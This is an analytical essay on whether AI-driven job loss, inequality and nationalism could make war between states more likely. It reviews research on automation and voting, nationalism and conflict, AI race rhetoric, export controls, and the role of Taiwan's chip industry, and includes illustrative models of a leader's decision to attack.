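Automation can decide a close election by changing a small share of votes. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have chosen Hillary Clinton in 2016 if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before. Donald Trump won each by less than one percentage point. If automation affected 10 per cent of voters and moved 5 per cent of them to a nationalist party, the party would gain half a percentage point. If AI affected 40 per cent of voters and moved 10 per cent of them, the party would gain four points,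 enough to change who governs in many countries.

### Economic loss or cultural change?

Many political scientists doubt that economic loss is the main cause of nationalism. Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argued in *Cultural Backlash* (2019) that support for authoritarian populists comes largely from older and less educated people reacting against decades of liberal change. Diana Mutz found that fear of losing status predicted shifts toward Trump in 2016 better than changes in personal finances did. If they are right, AI could make incomes much less equal without making many people nationalist.

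Anelli and colleagues (2021) found that exposure to robots still affected how people voted after accounting for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and traditional values. This is a demanding test because it excludes any effect that automation has through these attitudes, and losing a good job could make someone more hostile to immigrants. Suppose that automation raises a party's support among exposed workers by 3 points, and 2 of those points come from increased hostility. An analysis that holds hostility constant will detect only the remaining point. The study also found that automation and cultural attitudes affect each other's influence on the vote, so a purely economic or cultural explanation is probably wrong.

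An economic explanation also has to account for why people who lose out to machines often vote for right-wing parties, many of which do not promise more generous benefits. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) suggests that these people miss more than the money. The study, supported by Google DeepMind, where Jacobs is a researcher, surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter valued their job mainly for its pay and benefits. The rest cared more about purpose, company or prestige, and a fifth of workers would not leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary. Benefits can replace wages but do little to restore someone's standing, whereas a nationalist party offers membership of a respected group. The survey is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because it measured attitudes at only one time.

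### From the factory to the office

The political effects of robots may be a poor guide to those of AI, because robots replaced mostly manual workers, many of them men without degrees, who were already more open to the radical right. Jacobs found that workers aged 41 or under saw a substantially higher risk to their own jobs from AI than older workers did. The clearest losers so far are young graduates, whose politics are usually more liberal. In Germany's 2025 election, the socialist Left party came first among voters under 25 and the radical-right AfD came second, so discontent can move young people toward the left or the radical right.

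AI also affects jobs in different places than factory layoffs do. When a factory sheds workers, the whole town may decline, and its voters share the experience. Office jobs are mostly in large cities with other employers. AI has reduced hiring more than it has caused dismissals, so the people affected are scattered individuals who were never hired, and they may not think of themselves as a group.

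AI may provoke a bigger reaction than robots did because it could affect many more people, much faster. Unions once explained job losses to displaced workers and connected them to the political left, but in many countries office workers are less likely to belong to one. The researchers who studied robots plan to test whether weak unions helped the radical right, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. One of them, Italo Colantone, says in a summary from Bocconi University that firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so they produce wealth that governments could redistribute. But with AI, much of that wealth may end up in another country.

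### Whom people blame

Losing work to a machine makes people nationalist only if they connect the loss with foreigners, immigrants or a political class they believe has betrayed the nation. They might instead blame their employer or the companies that build AI. In the United States, those companies are domestic, and their famous, extremely rich owners are a natural target for the left.

Earlier research suggests that people easily blame foreigners for job losses caused by machines. Nicole Wu, a political scientist, found in American survey data from 2016 that workers at greater risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and favour limits on immigration. In experiments published in 2020, Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik told people about workers who had lost their jobs and varied the reason given. Support for restricting imports rose even when the cause was new technology, but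 not when it was bad management. So if voters blame AI layoffs on the greed or incompetence of particular firms, they may be less inclined to turn against foreigners.

In August 2025, 71 per cent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a ZipRecruiter survey that NPR cites, 47 per cent of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. Jacobs comes closer to showing whom people blame. Among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, those who valued work for more than its pay became especially likely to call the political system "rigged". This anger is directed at the people in charge at home, and socialists can use it as well as nationalists.

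Politicians will influence whom angry people blame. An American president who faced protests over AI could answer that slowing down would let China win, and Chinese leaders could blame unemployment on American chip controls. This would be Solt's mechanism, with the AI race as the distraction. It would also link domestic inequality to the rivalry most likely to matter for war. No study has yet tested whether such arguments persuade people who have lost work to AI.

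The evidence therefore covers only parts of the path from AI to nationalism. Payroll data show a gap among young workers that may be due to AI, surveys show a link between inequality and national pride, and election studies provide evidence that factory robots affected how people voted. The rest is a forecast that AI will widen inequality enough to change a country's politics, and an extrapolation that office workers will respond to AI as factory workers did to robots. A direct test would have to follow the same people over several elections and compare those whose work AI took over with similar people whose work it did not.

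## How nationalism makes war more or less likely

Even if AI made voters more nationalist, the risk of war would rise only if their feelings changed what governments demand, threaten or refuse to give up. In *Hypotheses on Nationalism and War*, Van Evera (1994) complained that most scholars assumed this link without explaining it. He proposed 21 hypotheses and left them for others to test.

In his account, nationalism is dangerous when a nation has to fight for its own state, wants to annex land where its people live under another government, claims a right to rule other nations, or oppresses its minorities. Nationalism that claims a right to rule other nations is the rarest and worst kind, and Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and imperial Japan all had it. Nationalism with none of these features may help keep the peace, because a people determined to govern itself is hard to conquer.

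Van Evera counted Chinese nationalism among the milder kinds because China has mostly left ethnic Chinese communities abroad alone. It has left Singapore alone, but it claims Taiwan as its territory. *Nationalism and Conflict* links wars between states to capable governments whose borders don't match the nation as nationalists imagine it, and China fits that description because of Taiwan. The United States has no territorial claim against China, so American nationalism would have to raise the risk of war in other ways.

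### What nations believe about themselves and their enemies

Nearly all nationalist movements spread myths. Van Evera describes myths that glorify the nation, deny its wrongs, or malign others. In 1912 the German general Friedrich von Bernhardi called his people "the greatest civilized people known to history". During the Korean War, Chinese writers described the United States as a "paradise of gangsters", while General Douglas MacArthur warned that China had a "lust for expansion".

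A nation that thinks itself superior may overrate its army, and two overconfident states may find no deal that both prefer to war. For example, if two evenly matched states would each lose a tenth of the value of what they are disputing by fighting, no such deal exists once national pride leads both to put their chance of winning above 60%.

Denying past wrongs gradually worsens relations between states. People who believe their country has never harmed a neighbour take the neighbour's complaints as slander and respond with hostility, which the neighbour sees as further proof of their bad character. A government that exaggerates a rival's malice may also come to believe that war is inevitable and prefer to fight early.

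Van Evera expects leaders to spread nationalist myths most when they need some popular support but represent only a narrow elite. Economic collapse makes the public more willing to blame scapegoats, and a weak press and weak universities leave the myths unchallenged. A dictatorship that can rule by force alone has less need for them. China's government censors its critics but also cares about public approval, so by this reasoning it has both the motive and the means to spread such myths. More people are free to correct myths in democracies, though scholars don't always do so.

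### Do nationalist states start more wars?

For *The Violent Consequences of the Nation* (2012), Schrock-Jacobson collected data on which states had nationalism, and of what type, from 1816 to 1997. In her statistical analysis, nationalism significantly increased the probability that a state would start a war, though some types were more dangerous than others. She argues that nationalist campaigns alarm a country's enemies and their allies, distort its strategic judgement and create groups at home that favour war. They also let governments silence opponents, and politicians may compete to appear the most nationalist.

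Her result does not show whether nationalism or conflict comes first. A government that plans a war has good reason to stir up nationalism beforehand, and people may become more nationalist because a neighbour threatens them. *Does nationalism cause war?* (OUPblog, 2018) reviews the usual charges against nationalism, including that it makes a cult of the war dead and encourages states to break up, and concludes that the case against it is not proven.

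Football offers a cleaner test of nationalism's effect, because luck partly decides which countries qualify for the World Cup and get a burst of national feeling. Between 1958 and 2010, most countries had to finish near the top of a group to qualify, and teams that qualified by one point were hardly different from those that missed by one. The political scientist Andrew Bertoli compared 142 countries that narrowly qualified or narrowly failed. Before qualification, the two sets of countries had started similar numbers of militarised disputes, which are explicit threats, displays or uses of force. In the World Cup year, the qualifiers became much more aggressive. If qualifying made no difference, a gap this large would appear less than one time in a hundred.

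The countries that qualified also took more aggressive action. On a scale from 1 for a threat of force to 20 for starting a war, their median over the next two years was 15, compared with 11 for the countries that had missed out. They were trying to change the status quo in 72 per cent of the disputes they started, compared with 54 per cent for the others. The effect was larger in countries where football is the most popular sport and in countries that were not democracies. Bertoli found a similar rise in aggression among 78 countries that narrowly qualified for or missed regional championships.

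Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017) gives separate figures for countries that played each other at the World Cup. The number of pairs with at least one dispute rose from nine before the tournament to 14 afterwards, and total disputes between them rose from nine to 21. These numbers are small, and a before-and-after comparison is less convincing than the comparison of near misses.

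Bertoli's main result is the best evidence that national feeling can itself cause hostile acts. But it concerns a short burst of excitement, and he studied disputes rather than wars, which were too rare to analyse. Qualifying for the World Cup might also embolden a government in ways that don't depend on national feeling, for example by making it more popular. Resentment that builds over years of job losses could have a different effect.

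National feeling can reduce violence inside a country. *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences* (Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante, 2019) studied football in sub-Saharan Africa. In the days after an important win by the national team, people were 37 per cent less likely than just before it to identify mainly with their ethnic group, and 30 per cent more likely to trust other ethnic groups. Countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations had 9 per cent fewer episodes of civil conflict in the following months. Since most armed conflicts today are inside countries, stronger national feeling could reduce the total number of conflicts while making those between states more likely.

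### Land that leaders cannot give away

Nationalism can also make territory politically impossible to divide, as Fearon noted when he compared modern leaders with the rulers who once bought and sold it. Suppose the two evenly matched states dispute a province, and each public would punish its leader for giving up any of it. Without that punishment, A would accept a share of at least 0.4, and B would let A have up to 0.6. If the punishment is as bad for each leader as losing 0.05 of the province, they can agree only on a share for A between 0.45 and 0.55. If it is as bad as losing 0.15, A's leader needs at least 0.55 and B's leader will allow no more than 0.45. No division is then acceptable to both, even though a war would destroy just as much as before.

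This example assumes that the public punishes leaders for compromising but not for fighting a costly war. If voters or generals also punish leaders who lose wars, fighting becomes less attractive and some deals become possible again.

Nationalist governments often agree to divide disputed land. M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, counted 23 territorial disputes between China and its neighbours since 1949, and found that China had offered compromises in 17 of them. It offered none over Taiwan, Hong Kong or Macao, which it regards as parts of the homeland. Stacie Goddard argued in 2006 that territory becomes indivisible partly because of how politicians justify their claims to it. If she is right, a leader who appeals to sacred history to win support may leave later leaders unable to bargain.

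But a government can leave a claim unsettled even when it can't compromise on it. China has tolerated not controlling Taiwan since 1949 by treating the question as unresolved rather than as a loss. The danger is greatest if something, such as a formal declaration of independence, forces an open decision.

### Threats that are hard to take back

In a 1994 article, Fearon argued that a public threat is more likely to work when the leader making it would be punished at home for backing down, a penalty known as audience costs. But if both leaders make such threats, neither can easily back down. The theory therefore predicts that where nationalists would punish retreat harshly, leaders will bluff less but will more often end up in crises they cannot escape.

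Audience costs do exist, at least in surveys. In a 2007 experiment, Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who had never made the threat. The historical evidence is weaker. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders seldom make clear threats, and that voters care more about the substance of a policy than about the leader's consistency. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had decided them.

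In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, Weiss (2013) argued that nationalist protests can help an authoritarian government show resolve, as public threats do for an elected one. Protests are dangerous to such a government because a crowd that starts by attacking foreigners may turn on its own leaders, and breaking up the crowd is also risky. When China's government allows protests, it shows that making concessions would hurt it at home, while stopping them signals that it wants to reduce tensions.

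After American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the Chinese government allowed large and sometimes violent protests outside American diplomatic buildings. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, the government prevented street protests and released the American crew after 11 days. Weiss concludes that these decisions did much to shape how foreign observers read China's intentions, according to American University's summary of her article.

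A government can show resolve without fighting by allowing nationalist protests. This works only because the government risks losing control of them. In its interview *Jessica Chen Weiss* (2014), about Weiss's book on nationalist protests in China, The Diplomat calls it an oversimplification to treat Chinese nationalism as a tool that the Communist Party can use or discard at will. Allowing protests is also dangerous, because a crowd might push the government further than it meant to go.

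Later work suggests that China's leaders have more room to retreat than this implies. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) used two survey experiments about China's territorial and maritime disputes. Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government never carries out. According to PoliSciData, a website about political research, propaganda that presented restraint as a step toward later success also raised approval. In experiments published in 2018, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston likewise found that the government could reduce public disapproval of backing down over disputed islands, for example by accepting United Nations mediation.

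Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Before she arrived, a prominent Chinese commentator suggested that China could shoot down her aircraft. The Chinese government let her land and leave, then held large military exercises around the island. Many Chinese internet users complained that this response was too weak, but their anger did no visible harm to the leadership. Audience costs seem most dangerous when a leader has said that a specific act will bring war, which China's leaders usually avoid doing.

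### War as a distraction

According to the theory of diversionary war, leaders in trouble at home start or worsen foreign conflicts to unite the public, blame outsiders or look competent. Suppose a president has a 20 per cent chance of staying in power if nothing changes, but would be sure to stay after a victory abroad and sure to fall after a defeat. Fighting improves this president's chances if the probability of victory is above 20 per cent, even if the country would probably lose. A president with an 80 per cent chance of staying in power would need a probability of victory above 80 per cent. The theory therefore predicts that conflicts follow domestic trouble and that insecure leaders start more of them.

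Diversionary war theory holds that leaders start conflicts abroad to distract from problems at home. In *The Limits of Diversion*, Fravel (2010) notes that two decades of statistical tests of the theory gave mixed and often contradictory results. He therefore examined two cases it should explain easily, Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. Both provided surprisingly little support for the theory.

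Newer statistical work has not resolved the disagreement. Jung (2024), in *Economic slowdowns and international conflict*, studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that a state is more likely to start a military conflict when its growth slows. When an autocracy targeted a democracy, the democracy was likely to be a trade partner that depended on it. Haynes (2017, summarised in Peace Science Digest's *The House Is On Fire, Should We Go To War?*) found that states with unrest at home were more likely to pick fights with stronger countries. He found no evidence that they chose traditional enemies, as would be expected if they were trying to exploit old hatreds. If Haynes is right, a troubled Chinese government might confront the United States, whereas Jung's findings would make a smaller democracy that relies on Chinese trade the more likely target.

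In *War and the Reelection Motive* (2013), Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder studied 48 democracies with term limits and found that leaders in their last permitted term were more likely to start conflicts than those who could run again. If leaders fought mainly to win votes, those who could run again should have been more likely to start conflicts.

Alkon and Logan (2025), in *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, tested whether discontent makes the Chinese public want a tougher foreign policy. Their survey of Chinese nationals used material about the coronavirus and an economic slowdown. The material had strong direct effects, but bad conditions at home did not change what people wanted their government to do abroad in any of hundreds of analyses. This counts against the idea that angry citizens push China toward conflict, but it does not rule out leaders starting a conflict in the hope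 of winning them over.

The clearest evidence that leaders use fighting abroad to distract from opposition at home comes from a conflict that had already begun. Between April 2015 and February 2022, international monitors recorded about 1.87 million ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine, or roughly 750 a day. *Diversionary Escalation*, by Ayers, Blair and colleagues, compares these violations with the timing of opposition protests in Russia. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), violence by Russian-backed separatists increased after protests, and Russian media became more hostile to Ukraine. The Becker Friedman Institute adds that President Putin's government used repression, disinformation and fighting abroad together.

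Because there were so many incidents, the researchers could match the fighting to protests far more closely than anyone can with whole wars. But other events could have caused both the protests and the fighting, and the separatists were fighting a war in which Russia itself lost little. One of the researchers, Konstantin Sonin, says that diversion can also mean escalating an existing conflict, not only starting a war. A government in trouble at home would therefore more plausibly send more ships or aircraft toward Taiwan than invade it.

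Trouble at home can also make a government more accommodating. Fravel found that China often compromised over its borders when it faced unrest, because it wanted its neighbours' help restoring order. AI complicates matters further because it could speed up economic growth while putting people out of work. Jung's results would then give no reason to expect conflict, even if millions were angry.

### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

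Nationalism in AI policy mostly appears as a comparison with a rival. On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face stricter rules. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive American news site. The next day he dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China.

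CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes other Republicans who spoke in similar terms that month. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing AI regulations into law would mean losing the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots".

Taken literally, Trump's slogan implies that AI, like a throne, can't be divided, because one country gets everything and the other gets nothing worth having. His opponents could also quote it against him if he later accepts a slower pace. Cruz's remark implies that which country owns the weapons matters more than how dangerous they would be, though it doesn't deny the danger. A Chinese official could make the same argument for China, and both governments would then have a reason to build the weapons.

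Even people who want AI to slow down can sound threatening to the other side. When Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace, he also wanted the United States and its partners to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so that they would have room to slow down. China's foreign ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI.

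China's leader, Xi Jinping, warned in June 2026 of losing control of AI, and said a month later that countries must work together to keep it under human control. But Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that his government sees calls to slow down as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Amodei spoke of democracies rather than America, but his plan would still leave China behind.

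### Is it dangerous to call it a race?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. It implies that only one side can win, which makes cooperation look foolish and leaves less room for careful thought about safety. It can also start a real race, as Rendall and colleagues also fear, and a real race would put safety and peace at risk. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared project instead. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* calls great-power competition suicidally reckless if AI is as dangerous as its makers say.

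The "missile gap" shows how talk of being behind can encourage a build-up. In the late 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim in 1960. By September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev had also exaggerated Soviet strength by boasting about his missiles, and the arms race had other causes.

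Others argue that the rivalry is real and that a prudent government should say so. An editorial in The Economist, which the Argentine newspaper Ámbito published in Spanish as *¿Se puede detener la carrera armamentista de la inteligencia artificial?*, takes the warnings about AI seriously but points to Ukraine, where even a small technological lead quickly matters on the battlefield. Even without a war, a lead in AI would help China with hacking and espionage. The Economist doubts that China would accept Amodei's plan, because the plan would keep Chinese AI in second place and neither country could risk the other breaking an agreement. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further, saying that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter.

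The Economist gives good reasons to watch what China can do and to invest in defence, but those reasons don't support the claim that the winner takes everything. That claim is the part of race language that makes compromise look pointless. A government can say that a rival has dangerous capabilities without saying that only one country can be safe.

Nobody has measured how much talk of an AI race changes AI policy. In Horowitz's surveys, Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries were doing so, so claims about a rival's programme can probably change public opinion. But tough language has not stopped the American and Chinese governments from talking. Trump acknowledged discussing guardrails for AI with Xi in May 2026, and China said the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue, though the White House did not confirm it. The public may let leaders talk tough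 about AI and then negotiate, as with bluster over territory.

### Export controls, national programmes and AI sovereignty

Export controls can turn a dispute about technology into one about national dignity. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. In August 2023, while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, the Chinese company Huawei launched a phone with an advanced chip made in the country. Chinese internet users celebrated the phone as a victory over her department's controls and jokingly named her its brand ambassador.

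Loosening the controls can cause offence too. In July 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, defended selling a weaker Nvidia chip to China by saying that the United States was not selling its best products and wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. China also had practical reasons to support its own chipmakers, so the insult may have affected when regulators acted more than whether they did.

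National AI programmes have also become a matter of prestige. Common Dreams reports that David Sacks, who coordinated the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, said the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power. In November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs. The mission is mainly about using AI and government data to speed up scientific research, but a cautious Chinese planner might give more weight to the comparison than to that purpose.

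Many other governments want AI sovereignty, which usually means control over the chips, data and models their country depends on. In 2024, India approved a national AI programme worth more than $1 billion, and France has promoted the French AI company Mistral. Firms encourage the idea when they can profit from it. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells AI chips, told a conference in Dubai in 2024 that every country should own the production of its own intelligence.

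Van Evera distinguishes nationalists who think every nation deserves a state from those who claim a right to rule other nations. AI nationalism can be divided in the same way. If a country accepts that others may have their own AI, its success need not threaten them, but a country that claims it must dominate AI gives its rivals a reason to resist. Most governments that want AI sovereignty do not seek dominance, and neither India nor France is likely to fight a war over it. AI sovereignty could even reduce conflict, because a country that does not rely on foreign AI is harder to coerce. But even a purely defensive programme needs advanced chips, and the United States may be unable to tell a defensive Chinese programme from an attempt to dominate AI.

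### Nationalists against war and against faster AI

Widespread nationalism may deter conquest. *Nationalism-as-Technology and Peace in Europe, 1815-1914* (de las Casas, 2013) compares nationalism to a military technology that lets a state raise a larger and more committed army. While only a few states have it, they are tempted to attack the rest, as Napoleonic France did. Once every state has it, each can threaten an invader with a mass army and a guerrilla war. De las Casas points to the peace between 1871 and 1914, which followed the spread of nationalism across Europe.

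That peace is weaker evidence than it looks. It held among the great powers of western and central Europe, but Russia fought the Ottoman Empire in 1877 and the Balkan states went to war in 1912. Alliances and the balance of power could also explain it. It ended with the First World War, in which nationalism helped governments keep millions of men fighting for four years, so nationalism may make wars rarer but also longer and deadlier. If the argument applies to Taiwan, a stronger Taiwanese identity would make an invasion harder for China, but it might also persuade Beijing that peaceful unification was becoming impossible.

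Nationalists also disagree about AI. The Economist lists Steve Bannon, a right-wing populist and former Trump adviser, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders among those who want AI to slow down. In 2025 Bannon campaigned against a proposal, backed by Cruz, to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. A nationalist who puts fellow citizens first can conclude that they need protection from American technology companies as much as from China. Vice President JD Vance disagrees, and called the companies' own requests for regulation a Trojan horse.

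If Bannon's view prevailed, the United States might develop AI more slowly, and China would then have less to fear from American AI. But Bannon is also strongly hostile to China's government. Slowing AI at home would not remove other reasons for conflict, and a nationalist who agreed to slow down might also insist on holding China back.

Putting one's own nation first can also mean staying out of other people's wars. The America First Committee campaigned in 1940 and 1941 to keep the United States out of the Second World War. Viktor Orbán, as Hungary's prime minister, refused to send weapons to Ukraine and ran as the candidate of peace, even though some Hungarian nationalists still resent their country's loss of territory after the First World War. But Hungary is a small member of NATO and had little to gain from a war of its own. Leaders of more powerful countries have more opportunities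 to abandon this restraint. Trump campaigned against foreign wars under the slogan "America First", but by 2026 his government was at war with Iran.

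## How the factors strengthen or weaken one another

Whether nationalism pushes a government toward war or away from it may depend on what its leaders believe about AI and what weapons they have. No study seems to have tested general AI, autonomous weapons, inequality and nationalism together, so any claim about their combined effect rests on reasoning and a few imperfect cases.

### Adding up and interacting

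Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on how strong the other is. Otherwise, their effects add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of war is 1 per cent a year and that either an AI race or nationalism alone would raise it to 2 per cent. With both, the risk is 3 per cent if their effects add up and 4 per cent if each doubles the existing risk. With four such factors, the figures are 5 and 16 per cent, so the difference matters a lot for a claim that involves four.

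Past wars can't settle whether the factors strengthen or weaken one another. Four factors, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and eight of those include general AI, which no past war has involved. Researchers also need far more cases to detect an interaction than a single effect, and great powers have fought few wars. War games offer a partial substitute. Katzke and Futerman cite one about a race to superintelligence in which states falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

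In Richardson's model of an arms race, grievances and reactions interact, because a grievance adds more arms when the two states react strongly to each other. One factor can also cause another, as when talk of an AI race makes people more nationalist, but this by itself doesn't make either factor more dangerous when the other is present.

### A worked example

Under the rough test, a leader strikes a rival's AI programme if b × q × L > C. Here b is how likely the leader thinks the rival is to gain an advantage, q is the chance that a strike works, L is the loss the leader fears, and C is the loss from striking. At the starting values (b and q at 0.4, L at 100, C at 40), the expected gain from striking is 16, which is less than the loss of 40, so the leader does not attack.

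Now suppose stronger belief in AI's power raises b to 0.8, nationalism raises L to 150 by making a rival's control seem more humiliating, and autonomous weapons cut C to 25.

| What changes | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does the leader attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 40 | No |
| Belief in AI | 32 | 40 | No |
| Nationalism | 24 | 40 | No |
| Cheap weapons | 16 | 25 | No |
| Belief and nationalism | 48 | 40 | Yes |
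| Belief and cheap weapons | 32 | 25 | Yes |
| Nationalism and cheap weapons | 24 | 25 | No |
| All three | 48 | 25 | Yes |

Belief and nationalism strengthen each other because the test multiplies them. Belief alone raises the gain by 16 and nationalism alone raises it by 8, but together they raise it by 32, which is 8 more than the sum. The extra 8 arises because a greater dread of the rival's control matters more when the leader thinks that control is likely.

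Cheap weapons reduce the loss by 15 whatever the leader believes, so their effect simply adds to that of the other two factors. It can still determine whether the leader attacks, because the leader does so only above a threshold. Belief alone leaves the leader 8 below that threshold, and the 15 from cheap weapons is enough to cross it.

Inequality affects the test only indirectly, most obviously by making people more nationalist. At the higher level of belief and the original cost, L must exceed 125 for an attack to be worthwhile. If AI widened inequality but this raised L only to 110, the gain would be about 35 and the leader would still not attack. The evidence that inequality increases nationalism is too weak to show whether L would pass 125.

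The prospect of nuclear retaliation outweighs all three changes combined. If the leader sees a 40 per cent chance that the strike ends in a nuclear exchange, and rates that exchange as a loss of 1,000, C is at least 400. Together, the changes produce a gain of only 48. Even if the leader thought the rival's control would be as bad as a nuclear war, with L at 1,000, the gain would be 320, which is still less than C, and the leader would stay at peace.

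These numbers are only illustrative, and slightly different ones would change the results in the table. For example, if autonomous weapons cut C to 23 instead of 25, they and nationalism would be enough to cause war without any change in belief.

### Taiwan and the chips

All the factors come together in Taiwan. China claims the island, the United States arms it, and the world's AI companies depend on its chips. Taiwan makes about a fifth of all chips but has 90 to 92 per cent of the capacity for the most advanced logic chips, according to estimates in *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026). Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the vast majority of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips there.

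Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that this could give China a second reason to attack, besides its wish to control the island, which is much older than AI. An attack would cut off the chips on which the American lead in AI depends, and might appeal to Chinese leaders who thought the United States was about to make that lead permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an invasion would hurt the West's AI much more than China's, because China is investing heavily in its own chipmaking, and warns that China could even gain a decisive advantage.

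A second motive can decide whether a state attacks even if it is weaker than the first. Suppose China's leaders value taking Taiwan at 30, after allowing for the chance of failure, and expect to lose 40 in the attempt, so they don't attack. If slowing American AI is worth another 16 to them, the total is 46 and they attack. AI would then have decided whether they attacked, even though most of their motive was taking Taiwan.

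The motive should weaken as the United States learns to make its own chips. The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) reports that TSMC is investing $265 billion in Arizona. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expected even chips made in Arizona to need packaging in Taiwan for some years, and thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of the island before 2030. They describe the time until then as a shrinking window for China. Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, though this does not mean he has decided to invade. A Communist Party congress late that year and elections in Taiwan and the United States in 2028 also fall within this period.

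The argument has a problem with timing, because China would have the strongest motive to attack when general AI seemed imminent, which is also when cutting off new chips would help it least. Losing Taiwan's factories would slow American AI over several years but would hardly stop a breakthrough that was months away, since American data centres would keep running on the chips they already have. The United States has about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 15 per cent, according to (admittedly uncertain) figures in Pham and Scholten (2026), *The Chain of Peace*.

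Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter more than AI in any Chinese decision. They consider it debatable whether Xi thinks general AI is close, and suspect Beijing may think American excitement about it is overblown. Faster American progress, tighter controls and more talk of dominance could change that view.

### Does dependence on Taiwan's chips deter war?

Many people have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They think Taiwan has a "silicon shield", a phrase from the journalist Craig Addison, because a war would deprive China of chips its economy needs and give the United States a strong reason to defend the island. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that AI could strengthen the shield by tying American and Taiwanese companies more closely together. In a January 2026 trade agreement, Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in American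 chip and AI industries.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* argues that chips make an attack more damaging to China's economy but probably would not decide whether China attacks. China wanted unification before Taiwan had a chip industry. If Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack whatever the damage to its economy.

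Some also doubt that the United States would defend Taiwan for its chips. Taipei Times' *There is no such thing as a "silicon shield"* (2025) argues that it would defend Taiwan for its location, even if Taiwan's economy were the size of Guam's. Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, doubts that any country would send troops for chips alone. He points out that a shield is usually the first thing an attacker hits, according to the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews. He also raises the extreme possibility that, if China invaded, the United States might destroy TSMC's factories in Taiwan and rely on the ones in Arizona.

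Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) compares the shield to the Confederacy's mistaken belief, in the American Civil War, that Britain would have to support it because British textile mills needed its cotton so badly. Britain stayed out and bought more cotton from India and Egypt. Chips are much harder to replace than cotton, and Taiwan is not withholding them to pressure anyone, but its customers are also looking for other suppliers.

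Pham and Scholten think the shield is real but that most people misunderstand it. TSMC's best production lines need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, along with German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals, so China could capture the factories but not run them. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the machines remotely. Japan, by contrast, could use the oil fields it seized in Southeast Asia during the Second World War.

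This is a good answer to the fear that China would invade to get the chips for itself, but a much weaker one to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, because an attacker that wants to keep chips from the United States succeeds even if the factories never work again. A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's quarterly proposed that the United States and Taiwan plan to destroy the factories in a war, an idea that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* rejects. If the attacker's aim were to deny chips to the United States, carrying out that threat would help it succeed.

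### How export controls affect the shield

American export controls weaken the shield, because a war can't deprive China of chips it is already barred from buying. Suppose China expects a loss of 40 from a war over Taiwan, including 20 from losing Taiwanese chips. If controls have already imposed 15 of that 20, the expected loss from war falls to 25. Cheap weapons produced the same change in the table, so export controls combined with a stronger belief in AI could be enough to tip the decision towards war.

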